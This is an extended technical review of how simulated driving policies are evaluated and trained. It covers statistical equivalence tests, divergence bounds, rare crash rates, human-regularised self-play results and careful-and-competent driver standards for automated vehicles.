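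With 100 turns each from the policy and the human drivers, the interval extends about 12 points either way, which is too wide for any result to pass. A policy that matched people exactly would need about 1,700 turns from each to have an 80% chance of passing. Under this test, collecting more data helps a good policy pass, whereas in an ordinary test it mainly reveals harmless differences.

Chen and colleagues come close to this form of reporting. They found that the layout of a lane reserved for automated vehicles had no detectable effect on travel time, and that any difference was within five seconds per 1.5-kilometre section, which takes about a minute to drive at motorway speed. A reader who can tolerate a five-second error can therefore treat the layouts as equivalent, which a result of "not significant" alone would not justify.

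Both kinds of test require independent samples, but samples of driving data rarely are. A car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second. If successive speeds have a correlation of 0.95, the 80 readings in an eight-second scene carry about as much information about average speed as three independent ones. Treating the 10,000 readings from 125 such scenes as independent would give a Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit of 0.019, when it should be closer to 0.1.

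The usual solution is to resample whole drivers or scenes instead of individual moments. WOMD's scenes overlap, so it is safer to resample its 20-second recordings.

Once someone has chosen a margin, equivalence testing is a rigorous way to check whether the difference between a policy and human drivers falls within it. But no statistical method can show whether a margin of five percentage points is too large, because that depends on the consequences of an error that size.

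### How small differences accumulate

Suppose a policy's action probabilities are always within a total variation of *ε* of a human driver's, whatever has happened so far. The policy and the human can then be paired so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − *ε* at each step. The probability that they make the same choices for *T* steps is at least (1 − *ε*)^*T*. As long as the rest of the scene responds identically to identical actions, the total variation between whole trajectories is at most

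1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

With *ε* = 0.01 and the 80 steps of a WOSAC rollout, the limit is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.55. A policy reaches this limit if it has a 1% chance at every step of braking in a way no person ever does, because it would then do so at least once in about 55% of its rollouts.

The same limit per step allows a larger total difference when the drive is longer or the policy makes decisions more often. With a limit of 0.01 per step, the bound on total variation is 0.33 for one car making five decisions a second for eight seconds (40 steps), and more than 0.999 for ten cars making 80 decisions each. To keep the total variation below 0.05 for one car's eight-second trajectory at ten decisions a second, the limit per step has to be about 0.0006.

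KL divergence adds up over time steps. An average of 0.001 nats per step becomes 0.08 nats over 80 steps, provided that forward KL averages over the states humans reach and reverse KL over those the policy reaches. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.20.

These bounds assume the worst case. Many small differences have no lasting effect. For example, a policy that brakes a tenth of a second early may still end up in the same place as a human driver. Meeting the bounds can therefore show that a policy is close enough, but a policy that exceeds them may be close enough too.

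### Why rare events need their own limits

The total variation between the policy's trajectories and those of human drivers is the largest possible error in the policy's probability of any event. If it is 0.01 and people complete a turn in half of all runs, the policy completes it in 49 to 51% of runs, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Now suppose people crash in one run out of 100,000. The same limit of 0.01 allows a simulated crash rate anywhere from zero to about one in 100, or about a thousand times the human rate. The total variation would have to be no more than 0.00001 to guarantee that the simulated rate is at most double the human rate.

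KL divergence does little better. If the two distributions differ only in that crash rate, one in 100 instead of one in 100,000, forward KL is 0.010 nats and reverse KL is 0.059 nats. Both are below the sampling floor in the example with 500 samples from each distribution.

Real crashes are rarer still. Yan and colleagues give an American rate of one crash per million miles. At that rate, a car averaging 25 miles per hour crashes about once in 18 million eight-second scenes. No realistic limit on overall divergence could control an event that rare, so crashes need a separate limit, preferably on the ratio of the simulated crash rate to the human rate. Near misses and serious injuries need their own limits for the same reason.

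Simulation can estimate the policy's crash rate for such a check. Estimating a rate of one crash in 100,000 rollouts to within about 20% takes roughly 100 crashes, or ten million independent rollouts. *SPACeR* runs about 212 scenes a second on one graphics processor, so this would take 13 hours. SMART, at 22.5 scenes a second, would need about five days. The human crash rate in the ratio has to come from crash records.

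### Do realistic simulators give the right verdicts?

For test traffic, the most important event is whether the planner under test fails. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real trajectories when that planner drives in the traffic. The planner's failure rate in simulation then differs from its true rate by at most *δ*. When a developer compares two planners, the errors could go in opposite directions, so the ranking is certain to be right only if their true failure rates differ by more than 2*δ*. Telling a planner that fails 6% of the time from one that fails 10% would require *δ* to be below 0.02.

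This threshold has a reason behind it, but *δ* is nearly impossible to measure. Whole trajectories have too many dimensions, and the total variation of a single feature, such as speed, can be much smaller than that of the trajectories. The alternative is to test directly whether simulators with higher realism scores give more accurate verdicts. Montali and colleagues note that it would be valuable to test simulators with planners that entrants do not control, but the challenge lets entrants control the automated car.

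Changing the traffic around the tested car can change the test result. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with ones controlled by a model learned from logs. This reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between simulated and logged times to collision from 0.062 to 0.015. On a set of hard scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed outscored the imitation-trained planner PlanTF by 75.2 to 60.3 in IDM traffic, but trailed it by 67.3 to 73.4 in the learned traffic.

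The new ranking may be correct, but nobody tested the two planners on a road. Learned traffic might also favour a planner that learned from similar data. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) offers another explanation for such shifts, which is that some score components reward staying close to the human log. The log is harder to follow when the surrounding traffic reacts, so planners that do not imitate people lose points even if they drive well.

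Distelzweig and colleagues found steadier rankings. They tested planners on their interaction-heavy scenes in several kinds of traffic and measured how realistic each kind was.

| Traffic | Realism score | Self-play planner | Imitation planner | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.64 | 59.5 | 33.3 | 29.1 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 46.7 | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 48.5 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
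| Replayed logs | 0.80 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 20.6 |

The three planners rank in the same order in all four kinds of traffic, so a developer could use any of the four to pick the best planner. But the self-play planner's lead over the imitation planner ranges from 1 to 26 points, and a developer with a pass mark of 50 would approve the self-play planner in one kind of traffic and reject it in the other three. Replayed logs have the highest realism score even though they cannot react to the planner, so the score does not show which result to trust.

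*Beyond Simulation* more directly tests that ability to react. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) first let a model control every road user, then made the recording car replay its log while the model controlled the rest. In one scene, the recording car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. The team counted a model as confused in a scene if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 after the switch, whether or not the score included the recording car.

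| Model | Realism score | Scenes with confusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5, retrained | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scores higher than TrafficBots on the benchmark's realism measure, but its confusion rate is twice as high. When TrafficBots was retrained with some road users following their recorded paths, it learned to handle cars it did not control. Its confusion rate fell by more than half, while its realism score dropped slightly. SMART did best on both measures, so more realism does not always come with more confusion, and four results are too few to establish a pattern. The test is also mild, because the car outside the model's control only repeats what a human driver did, while a new planner could drive in far less familiar ways.

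Research on search engines has gone further with the same question. *SimEval-IR* (2026) tested whether realism measures for programs that imitate search engine users predict how well those programs reproduce real users' ranking of search systems. Across 48 runs of four simulators, five of the seven measures did. A measure of how far down the results users click was about five times as predictive as a classifier trained to tell simulated users from real ones. When one of the two datasets was analyzed alone, no distance measure was a significant predictor.

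No driving study appears to have done the equivalent by ranking the same planners in several simulators and on real roads, then checking which realism measures predict agreement between the rankings. *SPACeR*'s planner test compares simulators only with each other and with replayed logs. Suitable paired data do exist. *Sim2Val* (2025) simulated events from an automated vehicle's road tests, replaying two seconds of each log before letting the driving software continue for eight. Measures such as lane-centring error and distance to the nearest road user correlated closely between road and simulation.

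*Sim2Val* uses this correlation to make road testing more efficient. The method takes the average result on the road and corrects it by the difference between the average simulated results for those same events and for a much larger set. If the simulator always overstates performance by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the error. The paper reports a squared correlation of 0.57 for one set of intersection scenes, which can remove up to 57% of the variance in the estimate. A developer who uses a simulator this way needs no fidelity threshold, but must run enough road tests to measure the correlation.

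## Does staying close to human drivers cost safety or performance?

A penalty for diverging from human driving restricts how a policy can earn its reward, so with perfect training the penalty can lower that reward but not raise it. In experiments the loss is often small, and human data sometimes makes the driving safer. One reason is that the reward doesn't capture everything that makes driving good. Another is that the test places the policy among drivers it did not train with.

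### One objective with two aims

Self-play methods that use human data all maximise some version of

expected task reward − *λ* × divergence from the human reference

The task reward covers reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. When *λ*, the weight on divergence from the reference policy, is zero, training is ordinary self-play. As *λ* grows, the policy approaches the reference, including its mistakes. In the earlier example of the six-second gap, people go half the time. If going is worth 0.05 more than waiting and the divergence is forward KL, the best policy goes 91% of the time when *λ* is 0.01, 65% when it is 0.075 and 51% when it is 1.

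Matching human drivers conflicts with maximizing reward here only because going has a higher reward than waiting. If the rewards were equal, any positive weight on matching humans would make the policy go 50% of the time, as the human does, without reducing its reward.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, started from imitation instead. Their method, RTR, minimises divergence from human trajectories under a constraint that forbids collisions and leaving the road. They point out that the constraint may not change the ideal solution, because the recorded drivers may commit no such infractions. The constraint helps because a model that learns from limited recordings commits them. In practice they turn it into a weighted penalty, which gives the same kind of sum as above.

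The training data consisted of 465 highway recordings of 20 seconds each, plus staged emergencies such as sudden cut-ins. Imitation alone produced collisions in 0.89% of cases in ordinary traffic and 12.1% in the emergencies. With a penalty weight of 5 and half the training in emergencies, the rates fell to 0.38% and 3.6%, while the distance from the recorded position after five seconds rose slightly, from 4.5 to 5.2 metres. Varying the weight between 1 and 10 made little difference to the collision rates or the distance.

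In RTR, reinforcement learning without imitation avoided infractions by slowing down unnaturally, whereas self-play policies trained without human data drive too fast. The difference probably comes from the rewards. RTR's reward only penalises infractions, and a car can avoid most of them by slowing down. The self-play policies are rewarded for arriving, and discounting makes an early arrival worth more. In both cases, human data compensates for a fault in the reward.

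### A cost among copies, a gain among recorded humans

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested human-regularised PPO in 2024 by letting it control one randomly chosen vehicle among replayed humans. These are the results on unseen scenes:

| Policy | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 67.40% | 7.00% | 27.30% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 76.30% | 9.25% | 14.65% |
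| Human-regularised, trained among replayed humans | 72.65% | 11.90% | 11.35% |
| Imitation alone | 43.95% | 19.05% | 14.40% |

Regularising self-play with human data nearly halved its collision rate. Imitation alone had about the same collision rate as the regularised policy, but it reached far fewer goals. Its collision rate also makes it look safer than it is, because the simulator removes a vehicle as soon as it leaves the road, and a removed vehicle cannot hit anything.

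The improvement was largest where paths crossed. On the training scenes, policies trained by self-play without human data collided in 40 to 65% of cases where the vehicle's path crossed at least one other. The regularised policy's collision rate was only 5 to 8 points higher among replayed human drivers than among copies of itself. More than 70% of the recorded paths cross no other path, so averages over all vehicles understate the improvement.

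The regularised policy did slightly worse when driving among copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained ten versions of each policy from different random seeds, using 50 scenes to save computing time.

| Average over ten seeds | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Left the road | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Collided | 3.3% | 5.0% |

The differences in goals and collisions are each nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. In the single pair of policies trained on 200 scenes, however, the regularised policy had the lower collision rate when each policy drove among copies of itself in unseen scenes, at 6.4% against 8.9% for plain self-play. Whether the penalty makes driving worse may therefore depend on the training set, but the ten-seed comparison is better evidence of its average effect when that set is small.

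The rise in road departures probably comes from the reference policy, which often left the road itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that the off-road rate increased with the weight on human data. The trained policy avoided most of the reference policy's bad actions but copied some.

### How much realism a stronger reference adds

*SPACeR* replaced the small reference with a much larger one trained on the full WOMD training set. The test covered only vehicles, in 2% of the validation scenes.

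| Policy | Realism score | Error of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SMART, imitation only | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| *SPACeR* | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

The imitation model CAT-K was still the most realistic, but it collided in 6% of cases and left the road in 9%. *SPACeR* reports lower rates of both for its own policy. On this evidence, self-play produces safer but somewhat less realistic driving than CAT-K, and a good reference closes more than half of the realism gap between plain self-play and CAT-K.

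Removing parts of the objective shows which parts produce the improvement. The team ran these reduced versions separately, so their scores differ slightly from those above.

| Training signal | Realism score | Error of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Task reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Task reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| KL penalty and infraction penalties | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
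| All of the row above, plus likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The KL penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain. The likelihood reward, which favours the reference's most typical actions, adds no measurable improvement. The last two versions, which have no reward for reaching a destination, score slightly higher than the version that has one. With a good enough reference, the policy already makes progress along the road because human drivers do, and rewarding it for arriving mainly makes it drive hastily.

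The trained policy can also be more realistic than its reference. A reference with only 0.3 million parameters scored 0.636 on its own, but the policy trained with it scored 0.732. Better references raised the policy's score very little. The reference has to indicate roughly which actions are human, and closed-loop training then removes many of the errors the reference makes when it drives.

This approach did worse in *RTR*. When Zhang and colleagues used a KL penalty towards a fixed imitation policy instead of comparing directly with recorded trajectories, the distance from the recorded position after five seconds rose from 5.2 to 25.7 metres. The collision rate in ordinary traffic hardly changed. The result may be worse than in *SPACeR* because the imitation policy in *RTR* learned from a few hours of highway driving, whereas the reference policy in *SPACeR* learned from about 500,000 scenes.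 The methods also differ in their actions and training traffic, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

### Does disagreement with log replay show better simulation?

*SPACeR* tested 38 motion planners: 18 self-play policies with different reward weights, 10 that chose among sampled paths, and 10 that followed versions of IDM. It took a weaker correlation between the planners' scores in its own traffic and their log-replay scores as a sign that its traffic was more realistic.

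A low correlation with log replay does not support that conclusion by itself. Suppose a simulator gave each planner its log-replay score plus random noise with the same variance as the planners' log-replay scores. The correlation would fall from 1 to 0.71, although the simulator would contain no new information about how people react. Simulated traffic that always yielded could also lower the correlation by making reckless planners look safe.

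The choice of planners allows a better test. One of the path-sampling planners had its collision avoidance switched off, and the team trained some self-play policies with rewards for colliding or leaving the road. In any useful simulator, these planners should score worse than versions without these faults. Checking how often the scores in each kind of traffic put such pairs in the right order would come close to measuring accuracy, at least for gross faults. For two competent planners, road tests would still have to establish the right order.

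### What thirty minutes of human driving changed

Cornelisse and colleagues used the same approach with more training in 2026. They trained policies through self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy trained on as little as ten minutes of human data. They then tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes, in which the policy controlled one car and the human drivers around it were replayed from recordings.

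The team counts at-fault collisions separately from all collisions. A collision is the policy's fault if the other vehicle is in front at impact and the policy's car is moving towards it. The policy is therefore not at fault when another vehicle hits its car from behind.

| Result among replayed humans | Self-play without human data | Spiced self-play, 30 minutes | SMART with CAT-K, full dataset |
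|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Reached destination without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

Human data cut the at-fault rate by two thirds and raised the realism score. However, SMART resembled the logs most closely but caused more than twice as many collisions as the spiced policy, so a higher realism score did not guarantee safer driving.

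The other rows make the result less clear. The share of fully successful drives did not change, because the policy with human data left the road more often, as in the 2024 work. Collisions that were not the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. A slower car is more likely to be hit from behind by replayed vehicles, which do not brake for it. Total collisions fell from 2.7% to 2.0%, but this drop is about the size of the reported uncertainty in the two rates.

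Ten minutes of data was too little. It reduced the at-fault collision rate to 1.4%, but the total collision rate rose to 3.9% and only 94.1% of drives succeeded. With 30 hours of data, the at-fault collision rate was 0.8% and 97.6% of drives succeeded, while the realism score stayed about the same as with 30 minutes.

The figure of 30 minutes covers only the recorded actions. Training also used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 WOMD scenes, which together contain about 125 hours of recording. The variety of scenes mattered a great deal. With 30 minutes of human actions but only ten scenes for self-play, the at-fault rate was 14%. Plain self-play had access to the same scenes, so the comparison between the two self-play policies is fair, but the comparison with SMART's data requirements is less fair.

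#### Severity and speed

Using human data reduced severe collisions by a larger proportion than minor ones. In the severity analysis, at-fault collisions fell from 213 without human data to 62 with it. Based on the shares above 15 mph, about 50 of the 213 were severe, compared with about one of the 62. The largest change in speed at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

Slower driving probably explains much of this. The policy with human data had less than half the displacement error along the direction of travel (5.6 metres) and about half the error across it (1.3 metres). In the videos, the team also saw it keep longer following distances, yield at intersections and avoid cutting in.

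The reward partly explains why the policy without human data drove faster. The team discounted rewards by 1% per step, so arriving was worth 0.68 points at step 38, the average without human data, and 0.53 at step 64, the average with it. Suppose the slower drive never crashes, and any crash in the faster one happens about halfway through and loses one point before discounting. The faster drive then earns more on average even with a 10% chance of crashing. A sensible developer would not accept that much extra risk for a quicker trip, and the human data made the policy less likely to trade safety for speed.

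A larger collision penalty or a speed limit might have a similar effect. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward simple to isolate what the human data contributed, so their results do not show how much of the improvement a better reward could produce.

#### Did SMART know where to go?

The self-play policies receive their destination, the recorded car's last position. The paper does not mention giving SMART this information, and *SPACeR* describes SMART's inputs as the road map, the initial positions and the movements so far, with no destination.

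The results also suggest that SMART did not have the destination. In about 29% of scenes, it neither collided nor left the road but still failed to reach the destination. A model that predicts plausible driving without knowing the destination would often turn where the recorded driver went straight, or stop a few metres short of the two-metre target. SMART's 65.4% success rate is therefore a poor measure of how competently it drives.

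The missing destination may also affect the collision rates, though less directly. For example, a replayed driver who saw the recorded car turn right might pull out behind it. If SMART goes straight instead, the replayed driver still pulls out. Giving SMART the same destination, or comparing only rollouts that follow the recorded route, would show how much of the difference between 1.6% and 0.7% comes from the training method.

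#### Harder scenes

The team repeated the test on the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most others, running each scene ten times.

| At-fault collisions | Replayed humans | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
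| SMART with CAT-K | 2.7% | not tested |

In the scenes that demand the most coordination, spiced self-play keeps a clear lead over plain self-play among replayed humans, but its range of 2.1 to 2.8% is level with SMART's 2.7%. Its advantage over SMART in the random scenes therefore did not carry over to these scenes, although the paper states that it keeps its margin over both alternatives.

### Drivers who cannot react

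The last column of that table uses IDM cars, which brake for the vehicle ahead, unlike replayed human drivers. In this reactive traffic, the benefit of 30 minutes of human data falls to 1.0 points, from 2.3 in log replay, and with three hours of data it almost disappears. IDM cars are poor stand-ins for people, so neither column gives the true benefit. But some of the advantage in log replay may come from driving at the recorded pace, because replayed vehicles can hit a car that isn't where the recording car was.

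The problem is plainer in policies trained directly against replayed humans. Cornelisse and colleagues found that these policies had at-fault rates of only 0.2 to 0.3% in log replay, lower than any of their spiced policies, but 0.8 to 1.2% among copies of themselves. They had learned to drive among vehicles that never give way or react to them, yet judging compatibility with people by log replay would rank them first in the paper.

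Log replay can still reveal dangerous habits. A policy that pulls out and relies on the oncoming car to brake will crash in replay, because the recorded car does not react, and on a real road it would at least annoy other drivers. But log replay overstates the danger of harmless differences. A careful policy that starts half a second late may be hit by a replayed car that any human driver would have stopped.

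Distelzweig and colleagues provide evidence of overfitting that does not depend on replay. In their benchmark, BehaviorBench, they trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. The policy with the simplest reward had almost no at-fault collisions in self-play traffic, but its rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars. Further training improved its driving in self-play traffic but brought no steady improvement among IDM cars. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping did not close the gap.

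The benchmark results do not clearly favour human data. In the interaction-heavy scenes, the imitation model SMART scored lower as a planner than self-play in every kind of traffic. The score is zero whenever a planner misses its destination, so it favours a policy trained to reach one. SMART also left the road more often than the other planners. A model can be good at simulating realistic traffic and poor at planning, or the reverse.

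### Safe driving without human data

GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, is the main evidence that a policy can drive robustly without any human data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that it travelled more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents when driving among copies of itself. It also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, where the other traffic was not made up of its copies.

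On WOMD scenes with IDM traffic, GIGAFLOW collided in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.61% when the car was moved along its recorded human path. Labelling errors and the IDM cars' departures from the log can both cause collisions, so the 0.61% is not a human crash rate. GIGAFLOW was on average 5.9 metres from the recorded position, so it drove safely without following the human closely.

GIGAFLOW required a more elaborate training setup. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms, which GIGAFLOW also varied from car to car. Some cars were penalized heavily for collisions and others very little, so the policy could not rely on all cars behaving alike. Distelzweig and colleagues put the training at ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres. They note that varying the reward still leaves design work, because someone has to choose the range for each term.

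They used the same technique for some of their test traffic, and it made the driving somewhat more human. Their self-play policy with a simple reward had a realism score of 0.64, and the versions with varied rewards scored from 0.65 to 0.68, which is less than halfway to SMART's score of 0.74.

#### An attempt to repeat it

Sisask and colleagues followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the policy in a real car. Their two networks scored only 17 to 30 on the CARLA routes. The networks were about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's size and had not trained on CARLA maps, so the low scores are weak evidence against the approach. The failures are more useful than the scores because they show which parts of human driving a reward can leave out.

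The reward penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the red-light violations the team examined, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators had different rules for cars already past the line.

The policy departs most clearly from human convention in who yields at junctions. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of the policy drove both cars without any collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the policy apparently relied on something else to settle priority.

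The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking, it passed in front of them in 15% of cases and behind them in 71%. Other habits did emerge without a specific reward. In 127 of 128 tests, a car that started in the wrong lane moved to the correct one before turning, although often only one to three seconds before a left turn.

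The collision rate among copies of the same policy would not reveal the problem at the junctions, because both cars follow the same unusual rule about who goes first. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first and might not brake for a car that had learned to pull out ahead of them.

### When human data helps and when it costs

Priority at a junction is a coordination problem. Either the main-road driver or the side-road driver can safely go first, as long as both expect the same order. A reward for arriving without a collision is roughly equal under either rule, so self-play may produce either one. Training on human data can then steer the policy toward the rule people use, with little or no loss of reward. This makes the policy safer among people because it follows the same rule they do.

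The timing of the penalty matters here. Suppose human drivers let the main-road car go first 95% of the time, while copies of a policy have settled on doing so only 5% of the time. The forward KL is 2.65 nats, which at a weight of 0.075 gives a penalty of about 0.2 points per decision. A car that alone switched to the human rule could lose up to two points by colliding and missing its destination, so the penalty would be too weak to change the settled rule. The same penalty could determine which rule the copies learn if it is applied before they have settled on one, and Spiced self-play applies it from the first step of training.

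No published result shows how much of the benefit of human data comes from shared conventions and how much from slower, more cautious driving. The encounters that Sisask and colleagues designed could separate the two. If a spiced policy were only more cautious, both cars would approach the junction more slowly, but which one went first would still be arbitrary. If it had learned the convention that the main road has priority, the main-road car would go first far more often than 41% of the time.

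A policy trained on human data from one place can learn the wrong driving convention for another, as NOMAD's policy did when it was trained on Boston recordings and used in Singapore. Wang and colleagues adapted the policy using Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of its drivers. The map gave the direction of each lane, and a generator placed cars and destinations on it. Self-play with a KL penalty towards the Boston policy raised the success rate from 42% to over 90%, and the realism score, measured against Singapore drivers, from 0.679 to about 0.765.

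Both aims improved together because the unchanged Boston policy was poor at both. But among the best versions saved during training, a higher success rate came with lower realism. Wang and colleagues leave the choice between the two to whoever deploys the policy. The conflict is commonly small while a policy still makes obvious mistakes, and it grows once those are gone.

Errors in the model of human driving can also make policies less safe. In both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, policies trained with human data left the road more often than self-play policies, although the recorded drivers did not. The policies were partly copying the model's faults. A better model should reduce these road departures, and the off-road rate among replayed humans fell slightly, from 1.4% with 30 minutes of data to 1.1% with 30 hours.

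When human drivers take risks, a policy trained to stay close to them will take some too, even if the reference models them perfectly. Bay Area drivers accepted 15% of 4.1-second gaps. Suppose that taking such a gap adds a 1% chance of a crash, which lowers the expected reward by 0.02 points, and that waiting carries no penalty. A policy trained on reward alone would never take the gap. With a perfect human reference and a weight of 0.075, the best policy would still take it 12% of the time.

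## When should a driving policy depart from human behaviour?

If a driving policy takes a 4.1-second gap 12% of the time because people sometimes do, that behaviour is useful in test traffic but a fault in a car with passengers. Montali and colleagues treat these as different tasks, with distributional realism as the aim of simulation, and safety, comfort and progress as the aims of planning an automated car's path.

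### Why test traffic needs human mistakes

Once an automated car rarely makes mistakes, most of its remaining risk comes from other people's mistakes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe an earlier simulation in which the same Waymo team put the company's software into reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had made the unexpected move, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Test traffic has to be able to produce the remaining 18%, so simulated drivers have to make mistakes too.

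Simulated drivers' errors also have to resemble human ones. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, recommends modelling how simulated drivers understand a situation, so that they can misunderstand it as people do. A driver who looks up late and brakes hard tests an autonomous vehicle differently from one who runs red lights at random.

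Serious errors are rare, so a tester may want simulated drivers to make them more often than real drivers do. If real drivers pull out blindly in one encounter in 10,000, a simulator can raise that to one in 100 and count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is then right on average, provided the tester knows the real rate of the error. Driving logs are too small to measure such rates, so NeuralNDE took its crash rate from police reports.

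According to the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. A deployed car that made the same errors as often as people do would lose much of the benefit of automation.

### One model for both jobs

Self-play trains the driver and the surrounding traffic together, so one model could be used for both. If that model reproduces human mistakes, the deployed car will make them too, but if it doesn't, the simulated traffic will make the test too easy.

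One option is to make carefulness an input to the policy. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a random collision penalty between 0 and 1 and included that value in the policy's input. They evaluated the policy at the maximum penalty, but the same network can also drive careless neighbouring cars at lower penalties. Pairs in which both cars had penalties below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a penalty that low in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of all pairs.

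Simulated cars trained with a low collision penalty drive roughly, but not especially like humans. They detect the other vehicle and have little reason to avoid it, whereas many human drivers crash because they did not look. For the final test, it is safer to simulate other drivers with a separate model fitted to human data, including human errors. This also exposes the deployed policy to drivers who do not share its habits.

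### Three targets for a deployed car

By default, imitation learning aims to match the average recorded driver, which is also the easiest target to measure. But that average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. If 5% of driving were impaired and carried ten times the crash risk of unimpaired driving, a car that only matched the average would crash 45% more often than a sober, attentive person.

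*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot points out that the roads differed, with half of Waymo's crashes happening on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to "safer than humans" as a target, calling it an unlivable standard.

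Lawmakers have mostly settled on a careful and competent human driver as the standard for automated vehicles. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet in force, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft principles of June 2026 set equal safety as the minimum. In the same month, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require these vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) and take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

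"Careful and competent" driving is easier to agree on than to measure. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) divides it into ten traits, including anticipation, patience and "roadmanship". The British government considered a numerical target, such as matching the safest few per cent of drivers, but left it out of the draft, which describes behaviour instead. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, and crashes can be counted only after the cars are on the road.

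Under the draft, a developer who compares a car with human drivers to show that the car is safe should use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. A realism score computed on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset would fit this badly, because the recordings are American and do not label which drivers were distracted.

**The safest feasible behaviour.** Some respondents to the British government wanted a standard above "careful and competent". Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it. A deeper difficulty is that a parked car is the least likely to crash, so what counts as "feasible" depends on how much delay is acceptable for each crash avoided. Whoever sets the standard has to decide that openly. One respondent also warned that people may drive more aggressively around a car they find too cautious.

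### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

To simulate a careful and competent driver in a test, engineers need a mathematical model of one. UN Regulation 157 provides two such models for motorway situations such as a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in close ahead. If the model driver would have avoided a crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

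The first, the "competent and careful" driver model, works in fixed steps:

1. It notices the other car once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It waits 1.15 seconds, made up of 0.4 for perceiving the risk and 0.75 for moving to the brake.
3. It brakes if the time to collision is under two seconds, reaching 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

The fixed delay is a problem when the other car drifts quickly. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide touches the line after moving 0.85 metres sideways. By the time the model can first brake, the car is 0.1 metres across the line if it drifts at 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres across if it drifts at 1.5 metres per second.

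The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts both cars' paths, then brakes in proportion to the threat. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a possible conflict and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against real drivers. They used 38 cut-in near-crashes from a study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each event, they removed the driver's braking, held the car at constant speed and let a model take over, while the other car kept to its recorded path.

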